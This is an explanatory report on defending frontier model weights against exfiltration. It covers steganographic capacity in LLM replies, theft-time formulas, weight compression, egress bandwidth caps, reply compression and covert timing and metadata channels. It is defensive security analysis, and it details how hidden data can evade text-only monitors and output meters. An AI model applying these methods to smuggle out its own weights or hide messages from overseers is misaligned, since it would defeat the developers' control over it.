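If a thief hides no more data than the entropy of the model's replies allows, no practical test of the text alone can reliably find it. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proves a general version of this. It starts from a puzzle posed by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their messages and will put them in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code. The warden would notice ordinary encryption, so they need letters that look innocent.

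Hopper and colleagues showed that the prisoners can succeed if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The warden can use any test that a computer could finish in a reasonable time and will still do almost no better than guessing. A defender can't really hope that one-way functions don't exist, because most modern encryption depends on them, and the encryption that protects everything else would probably fail too.

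The proof requires that the prisoners share a secret key, that their normal letters contain some real randomness, and that the writer can produce fresh samples of innocent letters at will. Hopper and colleagues warn that the last condition is the weak point, because a person can't write many independent versions of the same letter. In a later journal version, they show that secure steganography is impossible without this ability to sample.

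A language model meets the condition much better than a prisoner does, because malware on the inference server can have the model write any number of innocent replies and can share a key with the accomplices from the start.

The 2002 theorem established that data can be hidden, but not how much. *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2006) described a system in which the amount of hidden data approaches the entropy of the visible messages, provided that the messages are independent and come from the same distribution. Replies to different prompts don't quite meet that condition, but Rinberg and colleagues report that existing methods for language models already come close to the entropy. A defender should therefore assume that a skilled thief can hide nearly that much data in the replies.

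Making small changes to each reply doesn't reliably remove hidden data either. Postal censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted harmless-looking sentences in case they contained a code. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive this kind of tampering as long as the censor's power to change the text is limited.

All these results apply to a warden who sees only the text. Someone who also knows the seed can work out which word the real model would have chosen. Checking replies by recomputing them depends on knowing the seed.

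### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, turned these ideas into a simple formula. Their attacker hides the weights in replies to fake user accounts. The time needed is:

days = (weight size × compression ratio) / (output per user per day × accounts × hidden share)

The compression ratio is the fraction of the original size that remains after the thief has compressed the weights, so 1/32 means a 32-fold reduction. The hidden share is the fraction of the output that carries stolen data. Brown and colleagues also assume that the defender has the same probability p of discovering the theft on each day, and that the thief needs the whole model. The chance of finishing undetected is then:

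(1 − p)^days

The paper assumes a model of roughly GPT-4's size, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 2.88 × 10^13 bits (3.6 terabytes) in total. The thief has 200,000 accounts, each of which receives ten pages of text (240,000 bits) a day. The hidden share is 0.1, and p is 0.001.

The accounts together receive 6 gigabytes of text a day, of which 0.6 gigabytes is stolen data. At that rate, stealing the full weights would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and the thief would have a 0.25 percent chance of finishing. If the weights were compressed 32-fold, the theft would take 188 days and have an 83 percent chance of success.

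Pictures and sound make it much faster. The table adds one 1.5-megabyte image per account per day, and then half an hour of speech as well:

| Each account receives daily | Full weights | Chance of success | Weights compressed 32-fold | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | over 99.9% |

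Adding one image a day speeds up the theft 51-fold, more than the 32-fold compression does. This strengthens the case for letting only text cross the network boundary.

For text, however, the hidden share of 0.1 looks too high. Brown and colleagues took it from a 2020 paper whose method hid up to 5 bits per word in text written by an older kind of neural network. With their figures for page length, a share of 0.1 equals 3.6 bits per token. That is more than either estimate from compression and several times what Yang and colleagues measured. A thief who hid that much would probably have to write noticeably odd text.

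The next table keeps their other figures and changes only the number of hidden bits per token:

| Source of the figure | Hidden bits per token | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token allowed | 17 | 1,270 days | 40 days |
| Brown and colleagues' assumption | 3.6 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Compression with a general model | 3 | 7,200 days | 225 days |
| Compression with adapted models | 1.5 | 14,400 days | 450 days |
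| Branching factor, stories | 1.1 | 19,600 days | 614 days |
| Branching factor, exam questions | 0.3 | 72,000 days | 2,250 days |

The chance of stealing the compressed weights undetected falls from 83 percent to 54 percent with stories, and to about 11 percent with exam answers.

### How small a thief could make the weights

Developers already compress models by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of the original 16. They rarely go much further because the compressed model has to run quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights further, since the stolen copy can be slow to unpack and damaged at first, as long as some further training repairs it.

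Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on a billion tokens, about a seven-thousandth of what its makers had used. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 percent, the original model scored 56.5 percent and the compressed model scored 54.9 percent after this training. A model trained on the same tokens from random weights scored 25.6 percent, so the compressed model's ability must have come from the stolen weights.

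They describe this as 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. At 14-fold, the 188 days become 431, and the chance of success falls from 83 percent to 65.

The exam score also understates the damage. The repaired model could still pick the right answers, but it had become clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text. Brown and colleagues found that its average error rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which is equivalent to the branching factor rising from 27 equally likely next tokens to 40.

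The 32-fold figure in the formula requires half a bit per weight. The closest test used 0.58 bits per weight, and the small model's score fell to 48.4 percent, which erased about a quarter of its lead over guessing.

A larger model, with 7 billion weights, did worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score dropped from 70.5 percent to 48.5. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the small model got, so it is unclear whether its size or the shorter training caused the worse result. A thief with a stolen frontier model would presumably do much more repair training.

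Brown and colleagues suggest that very large models may be easier to compress, perhaps allowing up to 160-fold compression. They base this on Llama-3-70B, whose weights they compressed to 0.1 bits each while keeping them numerically close to the originals. However, they did not test what the compressed model could still do. Even a small average error can spoil a model if it falls on the weights that matter most, so the 160-fold figure needs more research before developers use it for planning. For a developer deciding how much protection to buy, 14-fold seems a fair working assumption and 32-fold a cautious one.

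The same paper tests several ways to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another idea is to keep rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, but Brown and colleagues found a way for a thief to undo the rearrangement. They had more success with watermarks, which are small changes to the weights that record where and when a copy was in use. The marks survived a little further training, though nobody tried to remove them on purpose. Watermarks don't slow a theft, but they could help investigators trace a stolen copy to its source.

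### How large frontier weights are

The leading developers rarely publish the size of their models. Rinberg and colleagues assume about 1 terabyte in their post on text compression. The commenter who supplied several of the traffic figures suggests 1 to 10 terabytes, and says Elon Musk has put Grok-3 and Grok-4 at 3 trillion weights each and Grok-5 at 6 trillion. At 4 or 8 bits per weight, that is 1.5 to 3 terabytes for each of the older models and 3 to 6 for the newer one. According to the same commenter, a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 mentions "multi-terabyte model weights". Brown and colleagues' figure of 3.6 terabytes is within the range of these estimates.

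Compression is easy to count twice when using these figures. If a server already stores its weights in 4 bits each, going down to 1.15 bits shrinks them 3.5-fold, not 14-fold. Starting from the number of weights is safer. Three trillion weights at 1.15 bits each take up about 430 gigabytes, and stealing them at Brown and colleagues' rate of 0.6 gigabytes a day would take 719 days. Six trillion would take nearly four years.

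A LoRA, a private add-on that a company may use to adapt a public model to its own work, is a much smaller target. Rinberg and colleagues put its size at 10 to 200 megabytes. If a company sends out 1 gigabyte of replies a day and a thief can use 1 percent of that to carry hidden data, the thief can copy out a 100-megabyte LoRA in ten days.

### Detection and accounts

Brown and colleagues give no evidence for their daily detection rate of 0.1 percent, which they say depends heavily on the situation. The 188-day theft would succeed 15 percent of the time if the rate were 1 percent, and 98 percent of the time if it were 0.01 percent.

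They also acknowledge that the rate should rise when the thief does more, which their formula leaves out. Suppose it rises in proportion to the number of accounts. Doubling the accounts then halves the time but doubles the daily risk, so the overall chance of getting caught stays about the same. The thief's only gain from hurrying is a newer model. Compressing the weights still helps, because it shortens the theft without adding accounts, but it uses computing power on the compromised servers, which the defender might notice.

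A fixed rate also implies that the chance of detection each day doesn't depend on how long the thief has gone unnoticed. In practice, a thief who has gone unnoticed for a year has probably found a method that the defender's tools can't detect. If there is an even chance that the defender can never detect the leak, the thief succeeds at least half the time, even over 6,000 days. The formula gives 0.25 percent for that case, so it may understate the risk of very slow thefts to the developer.

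The number of accounts is just as uncertain. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users and guess that a thief could control up to 0.2 percent of them, or 200,000 accounts, before someone noticed. With only 2,000 accounts, even the compressed weights would take 51 years to steal. Requests from these accounts must also reach compromised servers. If malware controls only a tenth of the servers and requests are assigned at random, the theft takes ten times as long.

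But ten pages a day is a figure for someone chatting, and agents produce far more. The 20 or so people in Rinberg and colleagues' rough count received about 0.7 gigabytes a day in total. At that rate, about 170 such people would receive as much output as Brown and colleagues' 200,000 fake accounts. A thief would find it much easier to set up 170 plausible business customers than 200,000 plausible individuals.

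A thief who also controls the gateway needs no accounts. Software there could extract the hidden data from every user's reply before forwarding the reply. With 100 million users, the service sends 3 terabytes of text a day, 500 times as much as the fake accounts receive. Even at 1.1 hidden bits per token, the thief could extract the uncompressed weights in 39 days, or in less than three days if they were compressed 14-fold. The gateway is also easier to attack than the inference servers and likely to get less protection.

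## Limiting the volume of output and compressing legitimate replies

If the developer caps the total data the isolated domain sends, a thief can't take out more than the cap, whatever code the thief uses and however many servers the thief controls. But the cap can't be lower than what honest users' replies need, so a developer who wants a tight cap also has to make those replies smaller.

### The argument for a ceiling

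Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a ceiling on outgoing data in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024). Most things that hackers steal, such as emails and source code, are small enough to copy out in minutes, but a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Greenblatt hoped that a service could send out less data over the model's lifetime than the weights contain. An attacker who had taken over every server would then still have to get past the building's physical security to steal the full weights.

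Whether that is possible depends on how many tokens the model writes compared with how many weights it has. Greenblatt argued that the two numbers are linked, because a developer that spent far more on running a model than on training it should probably have spent more on training a better one. He therefore expected a company's best model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in service as in training, and perhaps far fewer. The number of training tokens depends on the model's size. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule of thumb, a developer gets the most capability for its training budget by using about 20 tokens per weight.

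For example, a model with 1 trillion weights would train on 20 trillion tokens. Suppose it processes another 20 trillion in service, and a tenth of those are output. The 2 trillion output tokens take up 8 TB as plain text, while the weights take up 1 TB at 8 bits each, so a ceiling high enough for all the text would not stop the weights from leaving. But Greenblatt thought it plausible, if optimistic, that compression could reduce each token to 0.1 bits, in which case all the replies would fit into 25 GB. If the model processed a hundred times as many tokens, the compressed replies would need 2.5 TB, and the ceiling would again exceed the size of the weights.

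Greenblatt's example was a future GPT-6, whose compressed weights he guessed would take up 100 TB. If it wrote a short book for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, the books would take up about 10 TB at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of the size of the weights. That margin came mostly from his guess about the model's size. The same books would be twice as large as the weights of a 5 TB model, which is closer to the sizes that have since become public.

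Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that a developer could use this scheme to rule out theft of the weights, except by physical break-in, at fairly low cost. He gave about a 60 percent chance that compressing replies and restricting uploads would be a useful layer of defence even without a strong guarantee. He wrote that he was not a security expert, and that the largest uncertainty was the ratio of output volume to the size of the weights, which developers can estimate much better than outsiders.

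Greenblatt later found the strategy somewhat less compelling, because OpenAI had begun to release smaller models. From o1-mini's speed of 220 tokens a second, he guessed, with very low confidence, that it had about 100 billion weights. At 8 bits each, those weights take up 100 GB, which a service that outputs 1 TB of text a day sends in less than two and a half hours. Models like o1-mini write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so developers have a reason to keep them small and cheap to run. But users rarely need to see the reasoning, so it can stay inside the isolated network. The estimates of frontier weights given earlier also suggest that the strongest models have stayed large.

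A server can also keep text inside by generating several answers and sending out only the best one. For researchers who use the model heavily, Greenblatt suggested a second protected facility beside the first, with its own limit on what it sends to the outside world.

### Where the meter sits

A byte counter on the inference server wouldn't work, because an attacker who controls the server can falsify its readings. Separate limits on each server aren't enough either. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. The counter therefore has to be on the outbound crossing, where the traffic from all the servers has merged, and no machine inside the network should be able to change its settings.

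Greenblatt describes a building with a single entrance through which every cable passes. Splitters on the outgoing optical fibre feed several independent monitors. Some are made by a different process than usual, so that one hidden backdoor can't disable them all, and they show their counts on an attached screen instead of reporting over a network. The outgoing cable is also physically too slow to carry the weights out quickly.

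The slow cable is probably the most dependable part of this design. A 10 Mbit/s link carries at most 108 GB a day, whatever software runs at either end, whereas a monitor helps only if someone or something cuts the connection in time. Rinberg and colleagues expect a software limiter to need fewer than 200 lines of code, which one engineer could check in an afternoon. A guard that has to understand text and files is a much larger program, with many more places for a bug.

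The meter has to count everything that leaves, including error logs and the sessions of staff who maintain the servers. Greenblatt expects this traffic to be tiny in total. The packaging around each message matters more. A message with ten tokens for each of 128 users, at 0.1 bits per token, holds 128 bits of content, but the smallest Ethernet frame takes up 672 bits of the link. A compromised server could hide data in the padding. Greenblatt suggests writing a new, minimal network protocol that labels each group of users with 8 or 16 bits. Alternatively, the crossing could rebuild every frame so that none of the server's padding gets through.

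### Busy hours and several sites

A link sized for average traffic would delay replies whenever the service got busy. Suppose a service sends 1 TB a day, but its busiest hour runs at three times the average rate. A fixed-speed link must be fast enough for that hour, so a thief who filled it around the clock could take 3 TB a day.

Rinberg and colleagues point to a standard remedy, token bucket rate limiting, whose "tokens" are permissions to send and have nothing to do with a model's tokens. An imaginary bucket fills with permissions at a steady rate until it is full. Each outgoing message uses up permissions in proportion to its size, and has to wait if too few are left. Over t days, the total output can't exceed

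B + r × t

where B is the bucket's capacity and r is the rate at which it fills. With a capacity of 0.2 TB and a rate of 1.2 TB a day, the busiest hour causes no delay, since it uses 0.125 TB while 0.05 TB flows in. A thief could take at most 1.4 TB on the first day and 1.2 TB on each later day, instead of 3 TB. The developer can still put a fixed-speed link behind the limiter, in case the limiter fails.

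The ceiling also has to rise as the service grows. A service growing as fast as Google's API traffic did in 2026 would need a new ceiling several times a year. Each change gives an attacker a chance to trick or bribe someone into setting it too high.

Splitting the traffic among several sites slows an attacker who gets into only one of them. If ten sites share the traffic equally, each needs only a tenth of the output ceiling, so copying the weights out of one site takes ten times as long. But every site holds the same weights, so an attacker who gets into all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish as quickly as before. This is a danger if all the sites run the same software, because an exploit that works at one will probably work at the others. Smaller sites also tend to have more uneven traffic, so their ceilings add up to more than one shared ceiling would.

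### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. These "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", as Anthropic called them, restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights. Its security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. The limits were not yet as low as Anthropic wanted, but it expected them to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

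As a side benefit, setting up the controls forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. In a longer report on the same protections, Anthropic described them as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether other laboratories do the same. Anthropic wrote that many of its new security measures followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations, but that it believed this one was "more unique, experimental". That suggests it didn't know of many others using such limits in 2025. Google or OpenAI might still use them, and might have good reasons to keep them secret.

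In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress controls first among its notable security measures and said they make large thefts slower and easier to detect. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how much slower a theft would be. Anthropic also said in the report that ASL-3 does not cover state-backed attackers who can use previously unknown software flaws, the attackers that isolation is supposed to withstand.

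A newer risk report, published in August, described an internal model that appeared more powerful than anything Anthropic sold and that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A limit on output volume suits a model without customers well, because only staff need its output, and much of their work could also stay inside the isolated network.

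Anthropic has also moved closer to full isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October 19 it had prototyped its main workflows under what it called extreme security practices, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". If those systems serve the public, Anthropic will have to decide how much text can leave them.

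### Coding a reply with a small model

Plain text takes up much more space than necessary because most of it is predictable. Greenblatt therefore suggested placing the same small language model on both sides of the boundary. It could be a public model, or an old one that the developer wouldn't mind losing. The copy inside helps compress each reply, and the copy outside, on a server beside the gateway, helps restore it. Both sides already have the prompt, so only the reply needs to cross.

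Arithmetic coding turns a whole reply into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks what the sky was like, and the large model answers with three tokens, "grey and cold". For each of them, the encoder divides the current range among the possible tokens, in proportion to the small model's probabilities. It then keeps only the part that belongs to the token the large model wrote.

| Token written | How the small model divides the range | Range that remains |
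|---|---|---|
| "grey" | "clear" 50%, "grey" 30%, "dark" 20% | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| "and" | "and" 50%, all others 50% | 0.5 to 0.65 |
| "cold" | "wet" 40%, "cold" 40%, "windy" 20% | 0.56 to 0.62 |

Any number in the last range identifies the reply. The one with the shortest binary form is 0.5625, which is 0.1001 in binary, so the inner server sends the four bits 1001. As plain text, "grey and cold" would take 104 bits. The outer server finds that 0.5625 lies in the part for "grey" and writes that word. It then gets the small model's probabilities for the next token, finds that the number lies in the part for "and", and continues in the same way. A real system would also send the length of the reply or a mark for its end.

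A token to which the small model gives probability q costs −log2(q) bits. In the example, "grey" costs 1.7 bits. A token that the small model predicts with 99 percent confidence costs 0.015 bits, which is almost nothing. The average cost per token is

H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P) is the entropy of the large model's choice, and D(P‖Q), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of the small model's wrong predictions. The developer can reduce the second term by training the small model to imitate the large one, and both terms by training the large model to write briefly and predictably. Greenblatt would also send a seed in with each prompt, so that both sides know the random draws in advance. In principle, most of the remaining cost would then come from disagreements between the two models, though he wasn't certain which coding scheme would achieve this.

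The two copies of the small model must agree exactly, and rounding differences between chips can prevent that. If the outer server puts a boundary on the wrong side of the number, it decodes the wrong token. Every later prediction then starts from the wrong text, so the rest of the reply comes out wrong too. Rinberg and colleagues note that much of the earlier research missed this problem because it compressed and restored the text on the same machine. Using identical hardware and settings on both sides can prevent the problem but makes the system less flexible. The researchers also suggest restarting the code after every few bits so that an error spoils only one block, but they consider the problem unsolved.

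A well-compressed reply looks like random bits, so the guard can't check its text until the small model has decoded it. The decoder then becomes part of the boundary, which has the same drawback as putting a language model inside the guard.

### How far replies shrink

In a small experiment included in Greenblatt's post, his colleague Fabien Roger trained a larger model on a public set of questions and answers, then trained a smaller one to imitate its replies. With the temperature set to zero, so that the larger model always picked its most likely token, the replies compressed to less than 1 bit per token. Compression improved as both models grew, but Greenblatt thought it unlikely that this alone would reach 0.1 bits per token.

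In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues described earlier, a small public model, Mistral-7B, compressed chatbot conversations to 0.18 of their size as token numbers. Ordinary compression programs reached only 0.36 to 0.49 on a similar set of conversations. The team also trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten topics, which lowered the model's ratio to 0.09. Code improved the most, from 0.28 to 0.10, and role-play had the lowest ratio, 0.05.

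A working system has to choose the adapter before it decodes the reply, so the team built a program that chooses from the prompt alone. It picked the right topic only 55 percent of the time, but the average compression ratio was still 0.10, or 1.45 bits per token. Even a wrong adapter helped, because all ten adapters had learned how chatbot conversations usually go.

These methods are all lossless, so the user gets exactly what the large model wrote. A developer willing to change the wording can compress replies further. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 solve competition maths problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible, keeping enough for a reader to infer the answer. The rewrites were about four times shorter, but the coded size only about halved, from a ratio of 0.073 to 0.039, because the rewriting had mostly removed phrases like "Therefore" that take almost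 no space when coded. Choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered the ratio to 0.034.

Picking the most compressible version changed the share of correct answers by only a few percentage points. But the team didn't measure whether the short versions were clear, and a student who wanted to understand the solution would probably prefer the long one. The developer could give users a choice and charge more for replies that use more of the limit.

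### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method sends no text out of the network. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model outside the boundary, drafts an answer to the user's question and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about the draft, such as whether its approach to the third step is correct. Opus, the larger model inside the boundary, answers each question with one bit, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions don't need to be sent in, because Opus's side can run its own copy of Haiku to work out what they are. The answers take ten bits in total, while a typical Opus solution to a competition problem takes about 18,000 bits when sent as token numbers.

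Rinberg and colleagues report that this rescued between 23 and 72 percent of the problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model had solved on easier tests, and between 7 and 38 percent on harder ones. The 72 percent comes from only 12 problems. More importantly, they ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, so that nothing had to leave the isolated domain:

| Test | Rescued when Haiku answers | Rescued when Opus answers |
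|---|---|---|
| School maths | 19% | 23% |
| Algebra | 29% | 28% |
| Geometry | 28% | 37% |
| Competition maths | 11% | 7% |
| Short Python programs | 36% | 38% |
| Expert-level questions | 7% | 8% |

Most of the improvement came from having Haiku try again. Opus's ten bits added nine percentage points in geometry and much less elsewhere, and in competition maths Haiku did better without them. Haiku alone had solved 58 percent of all the competition problems and Opus 94 percent. Closing 7 percent of that gap would bring Haiku to about 60 percent, which a customer paying for the strongest model is unlikely to accept.

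These results may also be too favourable, because the team gave Opus the correct answer to each problem while it replied to the questions. A real service wouldn't have those answers, and the large model can mislead the small one when it is wrong.

The transcripts show why the method often fails. Sometimes Haiku checked each step of a solution that was wrong from the start, and Opus truthfully confirmed every step. On programming problems, Haiku asked whether to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a function takes) when the bug was elsewhere. Asking 100 questions instead of ten made little difference. Some facts are also very hard to convey this way. If Haiku can't calculate the square root of 17, a few yes-or-no answers won't give it the first five decimals.

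Rinberg and colleagues agree that the method isn't ready for use, and suggest falling back on ordinary coding whenever the large model detects that the small one hasn't recovered the answer. Replies coded that way would then account for most of the average compression ratio. If the questions worked for half of all replies and the other half needed a ratio of 0.09, the average would be about 0.046, only a twofold improvement over not asking questions.

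### From ratios to days

If a thief can use the entire allowance, the time needed to steal a model is

days = weight size / (daily text × compression ratio)

The table applies this to Rinberg and colleagues' example, a 1 TB model whose service sends 1 TB of text a day. The third column assumes that the thief first compresses the weights 14-fold, the working figure from the discussion of stolen weights. The last column is for a company that sends 1 GB of text a day and wants to protect a 100 MB private adapter.

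| Coding of replies | 1 TB model | 1 TB model, compressed 14-fold | 100 MB adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 1.7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Small model (0.18) | 5.6 days | 9.5 hours | 13 hours |
| Small model with adapters (0.09) | 11 days | 19 hours | 27 hours |
| Short rewrites (0.034–0.039) | 26–29 days | 1.8–2.1 days | 2.6–2.9 days |
| Yes-or-no answers (0.0006–0.0037) | 270–1,670 days | 19–119 days | 27–167 days |

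Rinberg and colleagues give 20 days for rewrites because they doubled a rounded figure of 10 days for lossless coding. Their measured ratios give the somewhat longer times in the table. The last row would apply only if the questions worked for every reply, and they don't work for some.

The ratios compare the size of coded replies with the size of the same replies stored as token numbers, at about two bytes per token. If the daily terabyte is plain text at four bytes per token, it contains half as many tokens, and the times in every row but the first roughly double. The 14-fold column assumes 16-bit weights. 4-bit weights shrink only 3.5-fold, which reduces 11 days to about three days rather than 19 hours.

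The adapter column shows that the scheme depends heavily on the size of what it protects. If the underlying model is public, an adapter can contain most of what a company wants to keep secret, and it is far smaller than the traffic of any large service. With replies compressed to 0.09 of their original size, a service that sends 1 TB a day needs a ceiling of about 90 GB, and a 100 MB adapter could leave under that ceiling in 96 seconds. Passwords, encryption keys and most source code are also small enough to leave quickly. A developer needs to keep such secrets off the inference servers or protect them some other way.

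A thief could also reduce the amount of data to take out by training a smaller model inside the data centre to imitate the original, then stealing only the smaller one. Greenblatt doubts this would be worth the trouble, because it would occupy many chips for a long time and someone would probably notice.

Greenblatt's more ambitious goal, a ceiling that holds for the model's whole life, looks difficult for a popular model. At the output estimated earlier for Gemini 4 Neon's API, a service would send about 113 GB a day at 1.45 bits per token, enough for a thief to extract a 3 TB model in under four weeks. To stretch that to six months, compression would have to reach about 0.2 bits per token, roughly seven times better than the best lossless result that Rinberg and colleagues achieved with a practical system. If the thief could also shrink the weights 3.5-fold, replies would have to be compressed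 to 0.06 bits per token. A model with a hundredth of that traffic would take years to steal this way even with today's compression, so the ceiling suits a model with few customers much better than a mass-market one.

### Would anyone notice?

A commenter on the post by Rinberg and colleagues objected to this kind of calculation, arguing that a thief who takes the whole allowance leaves no room for anyone else's replies, and that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours.

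They agree, and treat the times as a worst case that developers can adjust. A thief who can use only a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long, or 110 days instead of 11. They also think a hard limit is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. They distinguish thefts that finish before people can react, those that take days or weeks, and those that take so long that the model is obsolete by the end. An output limit rules out the first kind, and monitoring then has a chance of stopping the second.

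However, coded replies could make a theft harder to notice than the objection assumes. An arithmetic decoder turns any string of bits into text that is plausible under the small model. If a compromised server sends a piece of the compressed weights in place of a coded reply, the outer server will decode it into a fluent answer, much like one the small model would write by itself. An accomplice who receives that answer can encode it with the same small model to recover the piece, and wouldn't complain about the answer's quality. If the thief also controlled the gateway and used ordinary customers' replies, those customers would get worse answers, but no requests would fail and the meter would show normal traffic.

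Compressing replies therefore helps most against a thief who is willing to have the server send gibberish, because it cuts the stolen data each token can carry from about 17 bits to about 1.45 bits on average. It barely reduces the 0.3 to 1.5 bits per token that a careful thief can hide in natural text.

The developer also has to act on what it notices. In the table, a thief with the full allowance and 14-fold compression needs 19 hours to get past a ceiling set for replies coded at 0.09. A total outage would alert the engineers within minutes, but they might spend hours looking for a software fault before suspecting theft. Someone would then have to decide whether to disconnect every customer on a suspicion, and 19 hours may not be enough if the developer hasn't settled in advance who can make that decision.

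## Fixed reply formats and controlled timing

An output limit counts bits regardless of their meaning, so a thief can also hide data in parts of a reply that nobody reads. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, a reply with a one-sentence greeting also contains a 29-character identifier, the time of creation, the model's name, the reason the model stopped, a token count and an empty field for probability scores.

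A compromised server could hide stolen data in the identifier because it normally looks random. Each character can be any of 62 letters and digits, so the identifier can hold 173 bits. The words of a 500-token reply can hide 150 to 750 bits, at 0.3 to 1.5 bits per token, so a carelessly designed format could double the amount of data stolen through a predictable reply.

### Rebuilding the reply from its text

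Brown and colleagues assume in their estimates that the developer inspects all outgoing traffic and passes only traffic in the expected formats. The outbound crossing already rebuilds each reply, so it can keep only the request number and the plain text. The gateway then adds whatever fields the customer's software expects.

The sizes in this table are calculated examples for a 500-token reply, except where a row gives another quantity.

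| Part of the reply | What it could carry | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | 22 bits, if ten headers can come in any order | The gateway writes its own headers |
| Identifier | 173 bits | The gateway assigns one |
| Time of creation | 3 bits, if eight different seconds are plausible | The gateway uses its own clock |
| Probability scores | 5,000 bits, at ten bits per score | The crossing drops them |
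| Error code | 4 bits, with 16 codes | The crossing sends one standard error and counts them |
| Spelling in tokens | 50 bits, if 50 words each have two spellings | The crossing accepts only text |
| Order of sending | 716 bits for 128 waiting replies | The crossing sorts them by request number |
| Length | 9 bits, for any length up to 500 tokens | The gateway pads the encrypted reply |

Dropping the probability scores is the only one of these changes that many customers would notice. OpenAI can supply a score for every token and its most likely alternatives, which customers use to judge how confident the model was. Rounding each score to one of 16 levels would still leave room for 2,000 hidden bits per reply, more than the wording can carry. The scores also make it easier to copy parts of a model through ordinary queries, which is another reason to leave them out.

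The spelling problem arises when the server sends token numbers instead of letters, as it might to save space. The server could send "grey" as one token or two ("gr" and "ey"), and the user would see the same word either way, so the choice can carry a hidden signal. If the compression method needs tokens, the server can send plain text and the crossing can split it by a standard rule. The crossing should also decide how many tokens go into each streamed message, because the server could otherwise signal through the grouping.

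Padding hides a reply's length only from people who can't read the reply. An accomplice with an account can count the words. This doesn't raise the earlier estimates, because the text's entropy already includes the choice of where to stop.

### Signalling with the moment of sending

A compromised server can also leak data through the timing of its replies. Suppose it holds each finished reply for up to about a second and releases it at one of 1,024 moments, a millisecond apart. Each choice carries log2(1,024), or 10 bits. A service that sends a billion replies a day could leak 1.25 GB a day this way, enough to move a 1 TB model out in 800 days, or in 57 if the thief compressed it 14-fold. Running the real model again wouldn't expose the leak, because the server hasn't changed the text.

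Networks add small random delays, so a distant accomplice might not be able to distinguish reply times a millisecond apart. If the times are 50 milliseconds apart instead, a one-second window offers 20 choices, and the leak falls to 0.54 GB a day.

Streaming gives the thief many more chances to hide data in a reply's timing. If a 500-token reply leaves in 50 groups, and the server can delay each group by one of 16 amounts, the delays can encode 200 bits. At a billion replies a day, that is 25 GB a day. The wording of the same replies could hide 19 to 94 GB, so timing can be as serious a leak as the text.

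Opening the outbound crossing only at fixed times, say once a second, removes small differences in timing because all the replies that are ready leave together. But the server can still delay a reply so that it misses one opening and leaves at the next. Choosing between the two leaks one bit per reply, or 125 MB a day for a billion replies. A thief willing to keep users waiting for up to 15 extra seconds could choose among 16 openings, which would leak four bits per reply, or 500 MB a day.

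To remove the server's choice of when to reply, the crossing has to time each reply from the moment its prompt came in, for example by releasing it exactly 15 seconds after the prompt entered the isolated domain. A server that finishes in nine seconds then looks the same from outside as one that finishes in 12, and timing can leak information only when a reply is late. If the crossing turns late replies into errors and raises an alarm when more than one in a thousand is late, a service that sends a billion replies a day can leak at most 1.4 MB a day this way.

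The drawback is that a user whose reply takes ten seconds to write waits five seconds longer and sees nothing in the meantime. A less disruptive version still streams the reply, but at a fixed pace. The crossing might release ten tokens two seconds after the prompt and ten more every quarter of a second. A server that writes 50 tokens a second stays ahead of this schedule, and the last of 500 tokens arrives 14.25 seconds after the prompt. The developer also needs spare servers for busy hours, because a server that falls behind would produce errors instead of slightly slow replies.

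### The Defense Department's thresholds and the Pump

Military computer designers worked on the same problem in the 1980s. They used the term "covert channel" for any route that lets a program pass information against the rules. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, describes two kinds. In a storage channel, one program writes something that another can read, such as a false identifier. In a timing channel, a program sends information by changing how quickly something happens.

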